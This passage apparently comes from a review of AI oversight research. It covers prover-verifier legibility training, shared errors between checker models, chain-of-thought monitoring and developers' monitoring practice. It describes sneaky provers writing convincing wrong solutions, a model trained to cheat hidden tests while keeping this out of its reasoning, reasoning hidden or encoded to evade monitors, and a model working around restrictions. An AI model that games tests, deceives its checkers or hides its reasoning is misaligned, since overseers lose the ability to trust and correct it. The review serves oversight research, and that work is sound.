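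Sedoc and colleagues also had Sonnet play both prover and verifier. The gap on GPQA was 13.6 points, much smaller than with Haiku as the verifier. Sonnet wrote both sides of the exchange in a single response, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that an equal model is a worse checker than a smaller one. A separate copy of Sonnet that read only the finished argument might have done better.

### Models that share mistakes

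Kirchner and colleagues had suggested that an equal-sized verifier failed because it resembled the prover. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance between models by how often they give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong ones. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

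κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, accounting for the probability each model gives each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 others, without showing them the correct answers. All nine rated models that resembled them more favorably, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

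Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this pattern holds as models improve, choosing a verifier from another developer will protect less against shared errors than it does now.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at the effect on checking. They studied 37 models on nine tests and estimated how much more accurate a solver would be if it kept trying until a verifier accepted its answer. This gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the solver and verifier came from different families. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own.

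As models improved, they became less useful for checking their own answers and more useful for checking those of other model families. Self-checking may have become less useful partly because strong reasoning models already check their work as they go, leaving fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

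These findings make it more plausible that the equal-sized verifier failed because it shared the mistakes of the prover, which came from the same model family. Repeating the run with a verifier of equal ability from another family would test this. If that verifier became more robust over the rounds, the shared family would be a better explanation for the original failure than size.

### Reasoning that helps weak readers

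In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful models' reasoning is to a weak reader. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models on competition maths, the GPQA science questions and logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school admissions test. They then gave two weak models increasingly long opening portions of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, and recorded how often the weak models could finish the problem. Their measure of usefulness is the average success rate across all portions.

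More accurate models tended to produce less useful reasoning, with a rank correlation of −0.39 (−1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites). GPT-OSS-120B fit this pattern, ranking first for accuracy and eleventh for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was a clear exception, ranking third for accuracy and first for usefulness, which shows that high accuracy doesn't have to make reasoning hard for a weak model to use.

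Roytburg and colleagues next found that, on maths, more useful reasoning was also easier to check. When a weak model flagged reasoning as wrong, it was right more often if the reasoning came from a model that ranked high for usefulness. For the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini, the rank correlation was 0.90 with errors that the researchers had inserted and 0.87 with natural errors. Controlling for length reduced these to 0.84 and 0.48, so length accounts for much of the second result.

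On GPQA, no positive relationship remained after controlling for length. The researchers' explanation is that a weak reader can recheck a line of algebra but can't recover a missing scientific fact from the reasoning. Haiku had separated right from wrong answers on questions from this benchmark, so the competence needed to check them probably lies between that of these small models and that of Haiku. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different methods.

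The rankings changed little with the choice of weak reader. Those from Phi-3-Mini and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an average correlation of 0.90, and those from a third model, with 7 billion parameters, were largely consistent with them. So some reasoning seems to be more useful to weak models in general. This is encouraging for training with one small verifier in the hope that other readers benefit. But the study did not test people, and longer reasoning tended to score better. A small model can process thousands of words, but people may not benefit from reasoning that long, especially under a time limit like the 45 seconds given to Kirchner and colleagues' raters.

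### Checking answers and training against a checker

A model that checks solutions well at deployment can still be a poor verifier for training, because during training its scores also determine what the prover learns to write. A rare verifier mistake can become common if the prover learns to write solutions that trigger it.

A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong solutions would be very good at deployment. But if a sneaky prover tries 100 different wrong solutions during training, and each has an independent 1% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reinforcement learning then makes the accepted kind of solution more common.

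None of the checking studies trained a prover against its verifier in this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* has the nearest test, in which Sonnet was given the correct answers to GPQA questions and told to defend wrong ones. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates are low, but Sonnet could not learn from its successes, whereas a sneaky prover in legibility training would have used them to get more wrong answers accepted.

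A verifier used in training also has to reward the prover for explaining its solutions, and one that looks only at the final answer does not, however accurate it is. The equal-sized verifier's failure in training is therefore consistent with the finding that stronger models are often better checkers. To see how closely a verifier's accuracy is related to its usefulness in training, researchers could measure how well verifiers of several sizes check an untrained prover's solutions, then train a prover against each of them.

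## Using legibility training in oversight

A model may one day write a proof or program that no person could have produced, but people could still use it with some confidence if they could check it. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of a highly capable model that writes very fast sorting code, so compressed that programmers can't follow it. Legibility training is a proposal for getting models to produce work that people can check. People can't read and score every solution a model writes during training, so a small model scores them instead, in the hope that people can check whatever the small model can.

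The small verifier stands in for people only during training, and a person still reads the finished solution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* contrasts this with Self-Proving Models, a method from Amit and colleagues in which a verifier questions the model about each answer it gives after training. People write that verifier's rules by hand, so they can work out in advance what it will accept. The verifier in legibility training learns its own rules, so people can find out what it accepts only by testing it.

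### Choosing a verifier and testing it on people

The range of verifier sizes that worked in the original experiment may not carry over to other models or tasks, so a developer would need to train against verifiers of several sizes and compare the results. The developer can't calculate the right size from the abilities of the intended readers, because verifier size is measured in pretraining compute, which has no equivalent for people.

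The comparison would have to include people, because a verifier's approval doesn't show that people can check a solution. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded provers only for being convincing, verifiers generally became harder to exploit, but human raters' accuracy did not change significantly in the pilot study.

Raters should also see wrong solutions written to persuade them, which only the flawed pilot has included so far. Researchers should report wrongly accepted solutions separately from wrongly rejected ones, because if 95% of a deployed model's solutions are correct, a reader who accepts everything is right 95% of the time but catches no errors.

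### When the prover grows

Suppose that the limits on verifier size really are ratios. A developer who keeps the same verifier while building larger provers will then move down the scale:

| Growth in the prover's compute | Relative size of the unchanged verifier | Result at this size in the original experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹·⁸ | Worked |
| About 16-fold | 10⁻³ | Worked |
| About 158-fold | 10⁻⁴ | Failed |

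The growth factors are 10^(3 − 1.8) ≈ 16 and 10^(4 − 1.8) ≈ 158. If the prover's compute quadrupled every year, the verifier would reach 10⁻³ after two years and 10⁻⁴ after about three years and eight months. A verifier that started at 10⁻³ would reach 10⁻⁴ once the prover's compute had grown tenfold.

Enlarging the verifier by the same factor as the prover restores the ratio between their sizes, but a larger verifier may be a poorer stand-in for human readers, whose abilities stay the same. Roytburg and colleagues point out that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. A verifier that can fill in the step is unlikely to mark the solution down for skipping it, so the prover may learn to leave out steps that people need.

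A developer would therefore face two limits. Let P be the prover's compute, V the verifier's, and r the smallest ratio at which training works. Let H be the compute of the largest verifier that still resembles human readers closely enough to stand in for them. The verifier must satisfy

r × P ≤ V ≤ H

which is possible only if P ≤ H / r. In the original experiment, r was somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the largest usable prover would have between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much compute as H. Nobody has measured H. The main human study suggests that it is at least the size of the 10⁻³ verifier, for grade-school maths read under time pressure.

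This arithmetic doesn't apply if only the verifier's absolute competence matters. Even then, the verifier might have to grow, because developers build larger models partly to solve harder problems. But absolute competence is unlikely to be the only factor, since Zhou and colleagues found that the same checker missed more errors when the solutions came from stronger models.

One possible reply is to use a chain of verifiers. The largest model would write for a model with a hundredth of its compute, which would rewrite the solution for a model with a hundredth of its own compute, and so on until a person could follow the text. Three such steps would span a millionfold gap in compute while keeping each step within the range that worked.

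The idea appears to be untested. Each model in the middle of the chain would have to write well and also check solutions, and mistakes could build up. If each rewriting kept 95% of the correct solutions correct and checkable, three rewritings would keep about 86%. A chain also can't help if the final reader lacks the knowledge to check the solution in any form.

### Known answers, easy problems and accuracy

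Legibility training, including Kim and Lee's version with a translator, needs problems with known answers. But people would most want help checking solutions to problems whose answers nobody knows.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will also write legibly about other problems. They trained on only one dataset, so they did not test this. They also suggest replacing the missing labels with other signals, such as whether a model's answers agree with one another or how convincing they are. Rewarding convincingness alone is risky, because it eventually made the prover's accuracy collapse in their experiment. They cite more encouraging results from Khan and colleagues (2024), who trained models to argue persuasively in debates without using known answers and found that the debates helped both human and model judges. Unlike a lone prover, a debater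 has an opponent who can point out its errors.

Automatic tests can supply labels for some harder tasks, such as programming, but a program can pass the tests a model has seen and fail others. Both the sneaky and helpful roles would then depend on faulty labels. In other fields, a written justification may not be possible. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but struggle to explain.

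Grade-school maths also leaves the central case untested, where the prover's work is beyond the raters' ability. The raters could presumably have solved most of these problems themselves with enough time. The 45-second limit put them at a disadvantage, but a hurried reader can still understand any single step, even if they may not get to all of them. A reader who is out of their depth may not understand the steps even with unlimited time.

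The loss of accuracy could also discourage developers from using the method. Few would give up 20 percentage points, the loss in the original experiment, to make a model's solutions easier to check. A translator avoids most of that loss on easy maths but requires running another model for each answer. The translator also writes a text that the solver never used to reach its answer.

### Legible solutions and faithful reasoning

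A legible solution may not show how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues aim only for legibility, and argue that correctness matters more than understanding the model when the stakes are high. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof, because its validity doesn't depend on how someone found it. But overseers may also want to know why a model took an action, and a sound justification written afterwards can't establish that.

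*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem on which Claude Opus 4.5 derived the fraction 27903/32768 and then wrote that 27903 + 32768 = 237. The sum is wrong, but 237 was the correct answer, and Anthropic says the model had probably memorised it. A grader that checks only the final answer, like the one used in legibility training, would label this solution correct.

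Training a model to reason more faithfully can sometimes make its reasoning more legible too. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that training only for faithfulness raised legibility scores by an average of 1.5 points, while training only for correctness lowered them by 2.1. A language model assigned these scores by judging how easy the reasoning was to follow, so they don't show whether a reader could catch errors in it.

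### The case against rewarding visible reasoning

In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the prover's reasoning and its solution were the same text. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer, and developers can apply legibility training to either. Applying it to the chain of thought could damage a separate oversight method, in which another model reads the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

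Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this monitoring can work. First, the design of current language models limits how many steps of reasoning they can carry out before writing something down, so on a hard enough task some of the reasoning must pass through the chain of thought. Second, when developers reward only the final result, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good, so evidence of bad intentions may remain visible.

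Rewarding the reasoning removes that protection. A model might reason better, or it might keep the same plan and write more acceptable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that even rewards for style or valid steps could make the written reasoning less faithful. Rewarding the final answer may have a similar but weaker effect, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer.

Another risk of legibility training is that one network plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, so the model people eventually use has practised writing errors that a reader won't notice. Using separate networks for the two roles would avoid this. Kirchner and colleagues worried that pressure on the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions. This was one reason they suggested a translator. If the solver's weights stay fixed while the translator trains, as in Kim and Lee's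 experiment, the reward for legibility can't change the solver's reasoning. Monitors could then read the original reasoning while people read the translation.

Leaving the reasoning alone is also risky. Korbak and colleagues warn that extensive training on results alone may cause reasoning to drift away from readable English, much as Kirchner and colleagues' prover became unintelligible when trained only for correctness. Korbak and colleagues think developers might reasonably reward reasoning if doing so greatly improved a model's behaviour and made monitoring only slightly harder.

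### Training reasoning to be informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers should train models to be monitorable, and they do it without a verifier. Their reward measures how much a chain of thought helps predict the output that follows, beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for pair i is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ]

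where π is the probability that the model gives to an output and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are two pairs, and a one-token output has probability 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after both, the reward would be zero, because the output would not depend on which reasoning came before it.

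With this reward alone, the model could use a private code, in which its reasoning predicts the output but means something different to a reader. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for producing different outputs from the starting model after the same chain of thought. They also concentrate training on the least informative reasoning, and give the model no feedback from a monitor, which it could learn to evade.

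They tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. In one case, a model with 7 billion parameters had learned to write code that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones, while keeping this out of its reasoning:

| Measure | Before | After, with the penalty | After, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passed only the visible tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
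| Code that passed all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, but the model cheated much less. To find out why, the researchers gave the original model chains of thought written by the retrained one. The original model then solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% when it used its own. The new reasoning therefore helped the model write correct code and did not just look different.

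A second experiment began with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that the researchers had trained to reason more briefly. They measured monitorability by having a language model rate whether the reasoning was complete and understandable, and no people took part. On GPQA science questions, the method recovered 56% of the monitorability lost in that training and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

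Anwar and colleagues did not vary the strength of a monitor during training, because training used none. They did compare two monitors afterwards, on three sets of harmful requests. Each monitor read part of a model's reasoning and predicted whether the response would be safe. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after training:

| Test | GPT-4.1-nano as monitor | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as monitor |
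|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% |

Both monitors improved on every test, which suggests the benefit doesn't depend on one particular monitor. But comparing two monitors from different developers can't show how a monitor's size affects the result, and the researchers leave a fuller comparison to future work. They also leave open whether the method works on stronger models whose reasoning became uninformative unintentionally.

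The method's reward could be combined with legibility training. The verifier's score would encourage clear solutions, and the added reward would keep the reasoning connected to the output. In an earlier paper, some of the same researchers used a similar reward when training a model against a monitor, to stop the model from hiding its reasoning.

### What developers do now

Developers already rely on models that read other models' reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors all of the model's tool use, internally and among customers, and that the monitors see its reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic also monitors internal use of its models, and reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around restrictions in rare cases.

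These monitors differ from the small verifiers used in legibility training. In its published tests of Astra's reasoning, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent and highly capable model, as the monitor. The aim is to detect misbehaviour, so OpenAI has little reason to choose a monitor as limited as a human reader. People may still find it hard to follow reasoning that a highly capable monitor can interpret.

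Monitoring has also become less dependable. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In September, the company reported that the reasoning of its new Astra model was substantially less informative than its predecessor's, mostly because it was shorter and left out evidence that monitors needed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of "unchecked alien intelligence". Monitors that also saw the model's actions did better than monitors that saw only its reasoning, but they could still miss subtle misbehaviour when testers told the model to hide it.

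This decline complicates the advice to leave reasoning unrewarded, because monitorability fell even though OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought. One likely reason is that Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Korbak and colleagues had expected monitoring to become less useful if models could do more of their reasoning internally.

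OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model's own alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. The company is also looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity, and into training that makes models easier to monitor without teaching them concealment. Prover–verifier training doesn't appear in its outline of Astra's training or in its plans for monitorability. OpenAI may still use it, since developers publish only part of how they train their models.
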